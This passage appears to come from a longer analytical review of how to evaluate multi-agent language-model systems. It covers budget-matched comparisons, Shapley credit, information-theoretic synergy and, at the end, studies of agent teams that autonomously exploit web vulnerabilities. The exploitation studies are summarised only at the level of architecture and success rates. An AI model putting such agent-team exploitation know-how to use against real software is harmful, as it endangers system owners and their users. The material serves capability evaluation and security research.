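| System | Correct answers | Tokens compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7% | 1.0 |
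| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.3 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.4 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.4 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.5 |

Only EvoAgent, which repeatedly rewrites its agents' instructions, beat the single agent. About 65 of its roughly 101 extra correct answers came from one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, and it did worse than the single agent on five of the ten benchmarks. ChatEval and LLM-Debate lost even though they used more tokens than the single agent. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so their losses don't show how they would have done on an equal budget.

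The order changed on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that involve finding information, reading files and using tools. Jarvis, whose controller plans subtasks and assigns them to other agents, solved 77 tasks with 28% fewer tokens than the single agent, which solved 62. EvoAgent solved 60 with more than three times as many tokens. Each system ran only once, so Jarvis's lead of 15 tasks is weak evidence, but extra tokens can't explain it. The lead also fits Kim and colleagues' results, in which teams did best when they could research separate parts of a question.

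### Giving one agent the whole budget

Which budget to match depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If an attacker is short of money, the single agent should get the same amount as the team. If a software company will fix a flaw within a day, both should get a day, even if the team uses far more computing power in that time. If a safety team is considering a cap on total computing power, the comparison should match computing power. In each case, the agent team's budget should include planning, messages and combining answers.

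A single agent may not use all of its larger budget. The Qwen agent, for example, stopped after 1,307 of its 10,000 tokens. The evaluator can tell the agent to continue, or use the remaining tokens for further attempts. The evaluator can then take a vote among the answers, or use a checker to keep any that work. According to Yang and Shi, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) compared automatically designed teams with a vote over five answers from one model. The teams cost up to ten times as much and mostly did worse, except on one set of mathematics problems.

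*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* also tested a team design called DyLAN on difficult science questions. Agents described only as assistants got 54.4% right, and agents described as experts in the subject got 53.4%. The paper attributes the advantage of such teams to extra sampling rather than expertise. The comparison suggests that the role descriptions added nothing, but it doesn't test whether exchanging messages helped, because both teams did so.

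Evaluators can also learn from running the single agent on several budgets. In Tran and Kiela's study, raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 thinking tokens improved the single agent's average score by 12.8 points, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 added only 0.8. If the agent uses the extra tokens but its score levels off well below the team's, a larger budget alone probably doesn't explain the team's success. If the score is still rising, the evaluator should keep increasing the agent's budget until it equals the team's budget.

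## Shapley credit in a three-agent medical workflow

An equal-budget comparison can show that a group beat one agent, but not which members were responsible. Removing agents one at a time can also fail, because two agents that can each do the same job both get zero credit. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit that avoids this problem. It uses the score of every coalition, or subset of the agents, and gives each agent the average amount it adds to the score across all the orders in which the agents could join the group one at a time.

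### The formula

The Shapley value of agent i in a group of n agents is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that doesn't include agent i. |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the coalition's score, with v = 0 for an empty coalition. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before agent i. The second is how much agent i adds to the score of S.

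*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players. Agents A, B and C score 7, 11 and 14 alone. A and B together score 18, A and C score 21, B and C score 23, and all three score 25.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 11 | 12 |
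| C, A, B | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 |

The three averages add up to the group's 25 points. Leave-one-out credit would be 2, 4 and 7, which leaves 12 points unassigned.

Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties:

- The credits add up to the group's score.
- An agent that never adds anything to any coalition gets zero.
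- Two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get equal credit.
- If two tasks have separate scores, an agent's credit for the combined score is the sum of its credits for each.

These are reasonable requirements for sharing out a reward. None of them concerns whether a smaller team could have earned the same reward.

### What the calculation costs

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score of every coalition. A group of n agents has 2^n coalitions, counting the empty one, so there are 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Language-model agents succeed on some runs and fail on others, so the evaluator also has to run each coalition many times. With 100 runs per coalition, a measured success rate near 50% is typically off by 5 percentage points. A group of ten would take about 100,000 runs at that rate.

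Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by sampling joining orders at random. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) traces this method to Mann and Shapley's 1960 analysis of the US electoral college. With ten agents, each order takes ten runs, starting with the first agent alone and adding one agent each time. Those ten runs give a contribution for every agent. A hundred orders take 1,000 runs and leave a typical error of at most 10 percentage points in each agent's credit. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

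*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) gives error guarantees for a limited number of samples. If an agent's contribution always lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound implies that 738 sampled orders are enough to estimate its credit to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That precision is of little use in a large group. If any one of 100 agents would be enough on its own, each agent's true credit is 0.01, which is smaller than the 0.05 margin of error.

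*HiveMind* (2025) keeps the calculation exact but skips coalitions that couldn't complete the workflow, and reuses results that several coalitions share. It gives the skipped coalitions a score of zero. This is reasonable for dividing credit within a fixed workflow, but the zero isn't evidence that a lone agent would fail. The agent might have solved the whole task with different instructions.

### Three games with the same credit

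Suppose three identical agents score 1 if they find a security flaw and 0 if they don't. In the first game, any one agent can find it alone. In the second, it takes any two, and in the third, it takes all three. The agents are interchangeable and share one point, so each agent's Shapley value is 1/3 in every game.

| Measure | Any one suffices | Any two suffice | It takes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
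| Shapley value of each agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Leave-one-out credit of each agent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of the best single agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction term for each agent alone | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction term for each pair | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Interaction term for all three | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The Shapley value therefore divides the credit without showing whether the discovery needed a group. Leave-one-out credit can't distinguish a flaw that any one agent could find from one that takes two agents to find. The best single agent's score can, but it doesn't show whether the team needed two members or three.

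The interaction terms in the last three rows do contain this information. A coalition's term is its score minus the terms of all the smaller coalitions inside it. For a pair, this is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). Mathematicians call the terms Möbius coefficients or Harsanyi dividends. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) describes a positive pair term as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. This is synergy in the score, not information-theoretic synergy.

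The smallest coalition with a nonzero term is the smallest team that can score at all. It has one, two and three members in the three games, respectively. The Shapley value doesn't show this size because it splits each coalition's term equally among its members and adds up each agent's shares. When any two agents suffice, for example, each agent belongs to two pairs and gets 1/2 from each, then loses 2/3 as its share of the three-agent coalition's −2, which leaves 1/3.

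Reporting the interaction terms doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, because calculating all of them takes the score of every coalition. Averaging them can also obscure whether the group was needed. *Det-MASO* (2026), which trains agents to generate factors for investment portfolios, uses the Shapley interaction index. This measures how much more two agents add together than separately, averaged over the coalitions they could join. In the three games, the index for each pair is −1/2, 0 and +1/2, respectively. A reader could take the zero to mean that the agents work independently, even though finding the flaw in that game takes two of them.

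The sign of a pair term doesn't show whether contact helped. Suppose two agents each succeed 50% of the time. If they work separately, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, so their pair term is −25 percentage points. If contact raises the success rate to 90%, the term is −10 points, which still indicates redundancy even though contact added 15 points. To see this gain, an evaluator has to compare the pair's success rate with the pooled independent baseline, which is 75% here.

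The single-agent scores depend on the budget as well, since an agent that scores zero with its own share might succeed with all three.

An agent can have a positive Shapley value when the group would do better without it. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models puzzles in which each agent saw only part of the problem. With GPT-4.1-nano as the first agent and GPT-5 as the second, the pair averaged 0.756 out of 1. The Shapley calculation used individual scores of 0.352 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.932 for GPT-5. The weaker model therefore adds 0.352 when it joins first and subtracts 0.176 when it joins second, so its credit is the average, +0.088. The individual scores come from two copies of the same model sharing a puzzle, so they show the effect of changing a partner, not of working alone. With true solo scores, the formula could still give positive credit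 to an agent that lowers the group's score.

### Credit from one finished run

Jiang and colleagues try to avoid rerunning coalitions by working out from one log which agents' contributions would have been enough. They call the result the Semantic Shapley Value. Their method needs a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points, and works as follows:

1. Find the statements in the run that earned or lost points.
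2. Have a language model trace each one back through the earlier statements that support it, and record which agent made each step.
3. List every set of agents whose steps are enough to support the scored statement, and drop any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
4. Turn these sets into interaction terms, and split each term equally among its members.

They illustrate this with a four-agent example about a 72-year-old patient with chest pain who weighs 50 kg. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms from a transcript. Agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack, and also works out that the patient's low weight means halving the usual dose of an anticoagulant. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the transcript. Agent D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20.

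C alone is enough for the diagnosis, and so are A and B together. The interaction terms are +10 for C, +10 for A and B, and −10 for all three. C therefore gets 10 − 3.33 = 6.67 points, and A and B get 5 − 3.33 = 1.67 each. The prescription requires A, B and D, who get 6.67 points each, but not C, because A and B already supply a diagnosis.

| Agent | Semantic Shapley Value | Points lost without the agent's work |
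|---|---|---|
| A | 8.33 | 20 |
| B | 8.33 | 20 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 |
| D | 6.67 | 20 |

C and D have equal credit, although deleting C's work would lose nothing and deleting D's would lose the whole prescription. The sufficient sets are more useful than the final credits to an evaluator who wants to know whether the result needed a group, because they show that one agent's work was enough for the diagnosis, while the prescription drew on the work of three.

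Even the sufficient sets describe only how the agents divided the work in that run. C never tried to write a prescription, so the log doesn't show whether it could have. A single agent with the full transcript might have done everything, but the evaluator still has to run that agent to find out.

### The medical experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical questions with scoring rubrics. Three agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved separate parts of each case, and the system combined their answers. For comparison, the researchers scored all seven non-empty coalitions of agents and calculated the exact Shapley values. They also tried leave-one-out credit and asked a language model to estimate each agent's share directly.

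| Method | Model calls per case | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Total error across the three agents, in rubric points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 95.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 54.8 | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| Direct estimate by a model | 13.7 | 0.479 | 12.90 |
| Semantic Shapley Value | 13.7 | 0.814 | 6.61 |

A rank correlation of 0.814 means that, leaving ties aside, the method put about nine in ten pairs of agents in the right order. For 150 of the 175 criteria, it also correctly identified which agents were sufficient. The second result matters more for judging whether a group was necessary, because an evaluator could rank the agents correctly and still be wrong about which ones could replace each other.

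With three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation because it analyses one run instead of seven coalitions. With four agents and 15 coalitions, the reduction was 93.3%. The rank correlation fell to 0.665, but the total error was 5.7 points, slightly smaller than with three agents. Jiang and colleagues didn't test larger groups against exact values.

They also proved that the Semantic Shapley Value equals the ordinary one when whether the group satisfies a criterion depends only on which agents take part, the log contains everything relevant, the order of the messages doesn't matter, and no later message hides the effect of an earlier one. The medical workflow met these conditions by design because its agents worked independently, but groups whose members read and react to each other's messages usually don't. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method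 can divide credit for separate pieces of work, but not that it can detect a benefit from agents interacting.

Jiang and colleagues studied four workflows in which agents built on each other's output, with 50 cases per workflow. They had no exact credits for comparison, so they measured how much the score fell when they removed or corrupted each agent. The rank correlation between semantic credit and the loss from removal averaged 0.81. But each correlation came from the average results of only five agents, one of which only passed text along and had zero on both measures.

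In the medical safety workflow, the agent that assessed risk had 38% of the semantic credit but accounted for 5% of the losses from removing agents. The agent that recommended the next step had 22% of the credit and accounted for 78% of the losses. Credit and removal losses can differ like this when other agents make up for the missing one. In another workflow, an agent that only merged and formatted the others' work had very little credit, yet corrupting it caused a large loss.

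### Relying on a model's judgment

The method depends on a language model to decide which statements support which. Jiang and colleagues tested 160 of these links by deleting the supporting statements and having the same agent write its message again, and they confirmed 149. On average, the supported statement appeared in 96% of replays that kept the supporting statements and 2% of replays without them. Rewriting the text without removing the support made almost no difference.

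This test can catch a false link, but not a source of support that the model overlooked. In one case, agents A and B both connected a patient's arm ulcers with leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. The criterion required a statement that the ulcers "may indicate" it. The model rejected B's statement because B presented the diagnosis as certain, so A got all seven points when each should have got 3.5. Mistakes like this seriously mislead an evaluator because they make one agent look indispensable when another did the same work.

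The results also depend on which model does the analysis. When Jiang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with each of four other models, the new links overlapped with the old ones by 6% to 55%. The agents' rankings were more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, because models often described the same agent's reasoning in different ways.

Even the exact Shapley values depended on a model's judgment of whether an answer met each criterion. In 15 cases with 206 criteria, three repeated judgments disagreed on 22% of the criteria for at least one coalition. The main analysis excluded ambiguous criteria, so the correlation of 0.814 applies to relatively clear-cut ones.

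### Voting classifiers and team training

Calculating Shapley values takes much less computation when agents only vote, because the evaluator can recount saved votes instead of rerunning each coalition. Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021) apply this to classifiers, models that sort items into categories, in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*. A classifier's credit is the chance that it casts the deciding vote when the classifiers join in a random order. Rozemberczki and Sarkar used these values to choose smaller ensembles that remained accurate.

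Suppose three classifiers assign probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20% to the correct label. Their average is 60%, so the ensemble is right at a threshold of 50%. Rozemberczki and Sarkar score a coalition by adding up its members' probabilities and dividing by three, the size of the full ensemble. The first two classifiers reach 53%, and no other pair reaches 50%, so each of them gets a credit of 1/2 and the third gets zero.

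By this rule, the best classifier reaches only 30% alone, although it would have given the right answer without the others. The classifiers also never exchange messages. Their credits are useful for choosing which classifiers to keep, but can't show that the ensemble was necessary or that communication would help.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses Shapley values to train a language model on groups of attempts at the same problem. Attempts that follow the same line of reasoning share the credit for it equally, whereas leave-one-out would give each of them nothing. Similarly, if two agents do identical work and either is enough, each gets half the Shapley credit, because each joins before the other in half of all orders. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent gets almost no Shapley credit for duplicating another's work, but that isn't true in general.

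Some methods that use Shapley's name calculate something closer to leave-one-out credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner agent and the workers it assigns subtasks to. The paper gives the full Shapley formula, then replaces it with an approximation that takes less compute. A worker's credit is the team's score minus the team's score when that worker's part of the log is masked and everything else is unchanged. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero.

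SHARP can still be useful for training. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 32.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, a planner-and-worker method that gives every agent the same reward. But its credits are hard to interpret as measures of what each worker contributed. After training, 13% of workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% with zero. A worker could have zero credit because it did nothing useful, because another worker supplied the same information, or because the team failed either way.

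Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a formula with the same problem in *Shapley-Coop*. It keeps Shapley's weights but replaces the agent's contribution to each coalition with its contribution to the full group. Because the weights add up to one, the result equals the leave-one-out credit. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can gain 10, for a total of 9. Hua and colleagues correctly calculate a Shapley value of 4.5 for each agent. If a lone agent earns nothing, their general formula would give each agent 9, or 18 in total, which is twice the available reward.

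An evaluator can often catch such substitutions by adding up the credits. Shapley values always add up to the group's score. In the three games above, where the group scores 1, leave-one-out credits add up to 0, 0 and 3.

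## A group guessing game that tests for joint information

Shapley values divide a group's score among its members. Some researchers instead measure the information that the members carry, on the view that a group is more than a collection of agents if they jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and somebody wants to know whether the coins landed on different sides. Seeing one coin leaves the chance at 50%, which is zero bits of information, while seeing both gives the answer, which is one bit. Computer scientists call the function that checks whether two such inputs differ exclusive-or, or XOR.

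### Four kinds of information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. Some is redundant, meaning that either source supplies it. Some is unique to the first source and some is unique to the second. The rest is synergistic, meaning that it takes both sources together. This is partial information decomposition, and the parts obey three equations:

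I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

This synergy is a quantity of information, unlike the interaction terms in a Shapley game.

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers need another rule, usually a definition of redundancy. The coins are an easy case because, if no part can be negative, the whole bit has to be synergy. Now suppose an attack works only if a port is open and a password is weak. Each condition has a 50% chance of being true, and one agent knows whether the port is open while another knows whether the password is weak. Together the agents have 0.81 bits of information about whether the attack works, and each alone has 0.31. By Williams and Beer's rule, the synergy is 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas work through the same function with a different rule, which measures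 how much somebody could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source, and get 0.31 bits.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on which is best. Researchers can't combine all of their attractive features because some contradict each other.

Williams and Beer's rule finds the least information that any one source gives about each possible outcome, then averages these minimums. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this doesn't fully capture redundancy, because two sources can carry equal amounts of information about different things. If the target is the pair of coins, each coin carries one bit about it, and the rule counts this as one shared bit even though the coins are independent. Since the pair carries two bits, the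 equations then leave one bit of synergy.

The difficulties grow with the number of sources. There are 18 parts for three sources and 166 for four. In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues showed that they couldn't extend a leading two-source method to more sources without making some parts negative. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that, with three or more sources, no decomposition of this type can always make the parts add up to the whole. Researchers who study larger groups therefore usually measure pairs of members or calculate a cruder score for the whole group.

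### The game

Riedl (2025) did both in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50. The group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, all the agents hear only "too high" or "too low". They can't communicate, and they don't know one another's guesses or how many agents are playing.

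The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. Suppose the target is 83. If all ten agents guess 8, the total of 80 is too low, and if all ten guess 9, the total of 90 is too high. To win, three agents could guess 9 while the other seven guess 8, but nobody can assign these roles. Agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck here. They reasoned in circles about how 8 could be too low and 9 too high, without realising that the other agents' guesses had changed too.

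Riedl took the game from research on people, including *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2024). An earlier study, *Adaptive group coordination* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2009), found that small human groups generally did better than large ones. Likewise, in 7,150 games played by groups of three to fifteen GPT-4.1 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of winning by about 8%. At that rate, a group of ten has about 44% lower odds than a group of three.

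In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, or guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and adjust one's own guess to complement theirs.

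### Three tests and two shuffles

To look for synergy, Riedl recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target, and how far the group's total was from the target. Riedl then reduced each number to "high" or "low".

The macro test asks whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual agents do. Its score is

I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

where V_t is the group's error in round t and X_k,t is agent k's deviation from its share. The score comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, who call a positive result "causal emergence", although with observational data "causal" means only that one thing predicts another. In their simplest example, every agent picks 0 or 1 apparently at random, but the number of 1s tends to stay odd or stay even. No agent's choice predicts anything. If the pattern continues 90%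 of the time, the group as a whole carries 0.53 bits about its own future, so the score is 0.53.

The pairwise test measures synergy, which is the information about two agents' joint next guesses that comes only from combining their current guesses. Riedl took the median over all 45 pairs in each group. The triplet test measures how much information three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error, and how much more that is than the best pair among them gives.

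A short series of guesses can seem to carry information by chance, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round. This destroys any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing low, but keeps the group's total in every round. The other shuffle moves guesses in time, and Riedl's two descriptions of it differ. In the main text, it preserves each agent's own pattern over time and destroys the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders the blocks for all the agents together, which keeps the alignment within each block but destroys longer patterns, including each agent's own.

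### Results

The table gives results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Persona, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro score above shuffled data | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplets predict the group's next error | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
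| Triplets predict better than the best pair | Slightly (p = 0.03) | No | No |

Riedl concludes that groups of language models can have emergent synergy and that prompts can change how they coordinate. The conclusion about prompts is well supported because Riedl assigned them at random. Giving agents personas led to more groups whose members consistently differed from one another, and also telling them to think about the other agents increased this further. The prompt with this instruction also made the group's next error more predictable from its members' guesses. But three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than the best two agents' guesses, so the extra predictability came from agents sharing information rather than from three-way synergy.

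The evidence from any single group is much weaker. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the macro test at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The result is highly significant only when Riedl combines all the groups, so an evaluator assessing one group would usually learn nothing from this test.

The three prompts didn't produce significantly different success rates either. To look for a link between synergy and winning, Riedl measured pairwise synergy and redundancy over each group's first ten rounds. Neither predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). This coefficient means that raising either measure by one unit multiplies the other's effect on the odds of winning by 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need redundancy to pursue the same goal and synergy to play complementary roles.

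That is plausible, but the result is a correlation because Riedl didn't set the levels of synergy and redundancy. About 23% of groups finished before the tenth round and had no measurement, so the analysis gave extra weight to similar groups that kept playing. A separate analysis estimated that the third prompt raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but this estimate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

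With other models, the measures tracked success only loosely. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents won at most 14% of games under any prompt, yet their combined result on the pairwise test was highly significant. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups won 60% to 75%, but their combined result on the macro test was not significant (p = 0.66).

### Synergy without interaction

A positive macro score doesn't show that agents influenced one another. Suppose ten agents ignore the feedback and each other, and each agent's guesses drift slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next. If the guesses follow a bell curve and the evaluator records them as high or low, the group's error carries 0.41 bits of information about its next error. The ten agents separately carry only 0.24 bits in total, so the score is +0.16. For comparison, the median score in Riedl's experiment was 0.07 after correcting for time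 trends and chance. The drifting agents' score is positive because the sum of the guesses depends on all of them, so no single agent predicts it well. The informational synergy is real, but it comes from choosing a sum as the quantity to predict.

The result then depends on the choice of shuffle. Shifting each agent's guesses separately in time would leave the score at about 0.16, correctly showing no interaction. Reordering two-round blocks for all the agents together would break up each agent's drift and so reduce the score to about 0.03, and the ten independent agents would appear to pass the test.

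The pairwise test has a similar weakness because its target is the two agents' joint future, like the pair of coins. Suppose two agents act independently, and each repeats its last choice 90% of the time. Both redundancy rules that Riedl used would give 0.53 bits of synergy.

Riedl tried to exclude such explanations by removing linear trends and, in a separate check, by subtracting the behaviour of a simulated agent that does binary search mechanically. The macro result held in both checks. The pairwise result was less stable when Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. After removing linear trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the groups told to think about others failed. After subtracting the simulated agent's behaviour, only the groups told to think about others passed. Riedl trusts the second result more because its baseline is stricter, but the finding is weak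 evidence about which prompt creates synergy because it reverses with the baseline.

### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that researchers should base claims of emergence in AI on information decomposition. They object that "synergy" can mean a gain over independent agents in one field and an interaction between parts of a neural network in another, so researchers can't compare such claims or properly dispute them. They propose a common requirement that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

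They don't want to replace simpler measures, and they accept that the full calculation is often impractical. They acknowledge that the result depends on what the researcher counts as a part and on the chosen target, time interval and redundancy rule. They recommend reporting these choices and trying alternatives. They say researchers have to vary a feature of the system in an experiment to show that the feature causes synergy.

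This would make many claims clearer, because anyone who says that a group has synergy would have to state what the agents have joint information about, and a critic could then test the claim with another target or shuffle. But meeting this requirement doesn't show whether a discovery needed a group. One agent that sees both coins can answer the XOR question by itself. In the guessing game, a lone agent allowed to name the group's total, from 0 to 500, could always find the target within nine guesses by binary search. The game requires coordination only because its rules divide the total among ten agents that can't communicate. Riedl states that the study's aim is not to show that a team beats one agent.

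Riedl and Rosas come closer to that question in an example about people working with AI. On questions the AI couldn't answer alone, people still did better with its help than by themselves. Riedl and Rosas argue that synergy must explain the improvement, since the AI had almost no information of its own about the answers. The argument depends on measuring how each partner does alone, the same kind of baseline evaluators already use for groups. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy if the AI merely prompts somebody to use knowledge they already had, so an evaluator would still want to know whether a simple reminder would have worked as well.

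### Negative scores and single discoveries

Rosas and colleagues point out that a negative macro score is inconclusive because redundancy can hide synergy. If ten agents all carry the same 0.2 bits about the group's next error, the score subtracts two bits when it should subtract only 0.2. In the invented security audit, the five agents' reports together carry 5.6 bits about where the flaw is, but the amounts each report carries alone add up to 6.9 bits because reports of finding nothing partly overlap. The score is therefore −1.3 bits, even though the group always finds the flaw and a lone agent with one hour usually doesn't.

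*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the information that all the members share. The researchers tested the correction on six schools of ten fish, measuring how well the school's centre predicted its own movement. The average score was −0.01 before the correction and 0.98 after it. The correction requires choosing a redundancy rule, which brings back the disagreement that the simpler score avoids.

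Sas and colleagues also had 10,000 time steps for each school, whereas a guessing game might last only 20 rounds. If two agents just tossed coins for 20 rounds, their tosses would seem to provide roughly 0.3 bits of information about their next joint tosses. Riedl reduced such errors by using only two levels, correcting the estimates and pooling hundreds of groups.

None of this is possible for a discovery that happened once, because information measures depend on how often different outcomes follow different states of the agents, and a single success has only one outcome. The log of a long run may contain thousands of messages, but the evaluator would have to turn them into comparable measurements and choose a number to represent the group's progress. Even then, the result would describe how the agents behaved during the run and wouldn't show whether one of them could have taken the final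 step alone. If the evaluator can repeat the run hundreds of times to measure synergy, it would be more direct to have the agents work without contact in some of those runs and count how often they succeed.

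## Teams of agents that search for software vulnerabilities

Searching for software flaws is a good task for comparing agents with and without communication between them, because a tester can usually check whether a reported flaw is real. It also resembles the tests evaluators already run to see whether a model could help an attacker.

### A planner, a manager and six specialists

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that a lone GPT-4 agent could exploit 87% of 15 published flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap with a team of agents. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the people running the software don't yet know about. Zhu and colleagues thought a lone agent failed because its context filled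 up and because it struggled to drop one line of attack and try another.

The team has a planner that explores a website and decides which pages and kinds of flaw to try. A manager chooses which specialists to send, reads the results of their earlier runs, and can send them back with more detailed instructions. Four of the six specialists handle one kind of web flaw each, one runs an automatic scanner, and one is a generalist. Each specialist has its own prompt and five or six documents, and two have extra tools.

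The benchmark had 14 flaws in open-source web software, all published after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. The researchers ran copies of the software in isolation and read the agents' logs to confirm each success. The team of agents succeeded in 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. The researchers give the other results mostly as ratios. The following whole numbers fit if each flaw got five runs, or 70 in all.

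| Arrangement | Successful runs (of 70) | Flaws exploited at least once (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 13 | 6 |
| Team without the documents | 6 | 5 |
| Team with one generalist instead of specialists | 6 | 3 |
| Specialists chosen at random, no planner or manager | 1 | 1 |
| One agent, no description of the flaw | 3 | 3 |

A difference of three flaws out of 14 could easily be due to chance. The gap in successful runs is wider, but the team's 13 successes came from only six flaws, so they are far from independent.

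The lone agent's three successes were on three different flaws, which suggests that it hadn't run out of flaws it could exploit. Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many new species they would find with twice the effort. By that method, another five attempts per flaw would add about three more flaws, enough to match the team's six. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only three successes, but the number of attempts could plausibly explain the whole difference between the team and the lone agent on this measure.

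### More agents or more knowledge

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the ablations that the specialists, the documents and the hierarchy are all necessary. Their results are stronger evidence that the system needed the specialists' prompts, tools and documents than that it needed several agents. Replacing the specialists with a generalist removed their prompts and special tools as well as the division of labour. Removing only the documents halved the number of successful runs, although the number of agents stayed the same.

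Choosing specialists at random hurt performance the most, so exploring the site and choosing what to try were important. But a lone agent can also explore a site, and it wouldn't normally choose at random, so this result doesn't show that a group was needed.

The study lacks a comparison with a single agent that has all of the thirty or so documents, every tool, the team's whole budget and the ability to start again after a failure. In one run, the manager called three specialists three times each, and one succeeded only on its third try. One attempt by the team can therefore include nine attempts by specialists. The team probably didn't spend several times as much money as a single agent, since its runs cost an average of $4.39, compared with $3.52 for the earlier single agent. However, that agent was told which flaw to look for and worked on a different set of flaws.

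If the better-equipped agent also exploited six flaws, knowledge and retries would be enough to explain the team's result. If it still exploited only three, evaluators would next let it clear its context before trying each new kind of flaw, so that it played each specialist in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* found that a single agent working this way often does as well as separate agents that act one after another. If that also failed, the evidence that the result needed a team would be much stronger.

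The logs contain some signs that passing on information helped. After one specialist's attempts failed, the manager sent another to a narrower part of the same site, and the second specialist succeeded on its first run. An evaluator could test whether the information helped by keeping every agent but hiding the earlier results from the manager.

### Forty-five agents with a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a much larger search. The researchers gave 45 agents their own virtual machines, a shared forum, and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. The researchers also ran a comparison in which agents worked in parallel without contact, each on a section of code assigned in advance.

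The results with Claude Mythos Preview were as follows. The figures for core directories, which hold each project's main code, are approximate because Anthropic says only that roughly half of what the group found was outside them.

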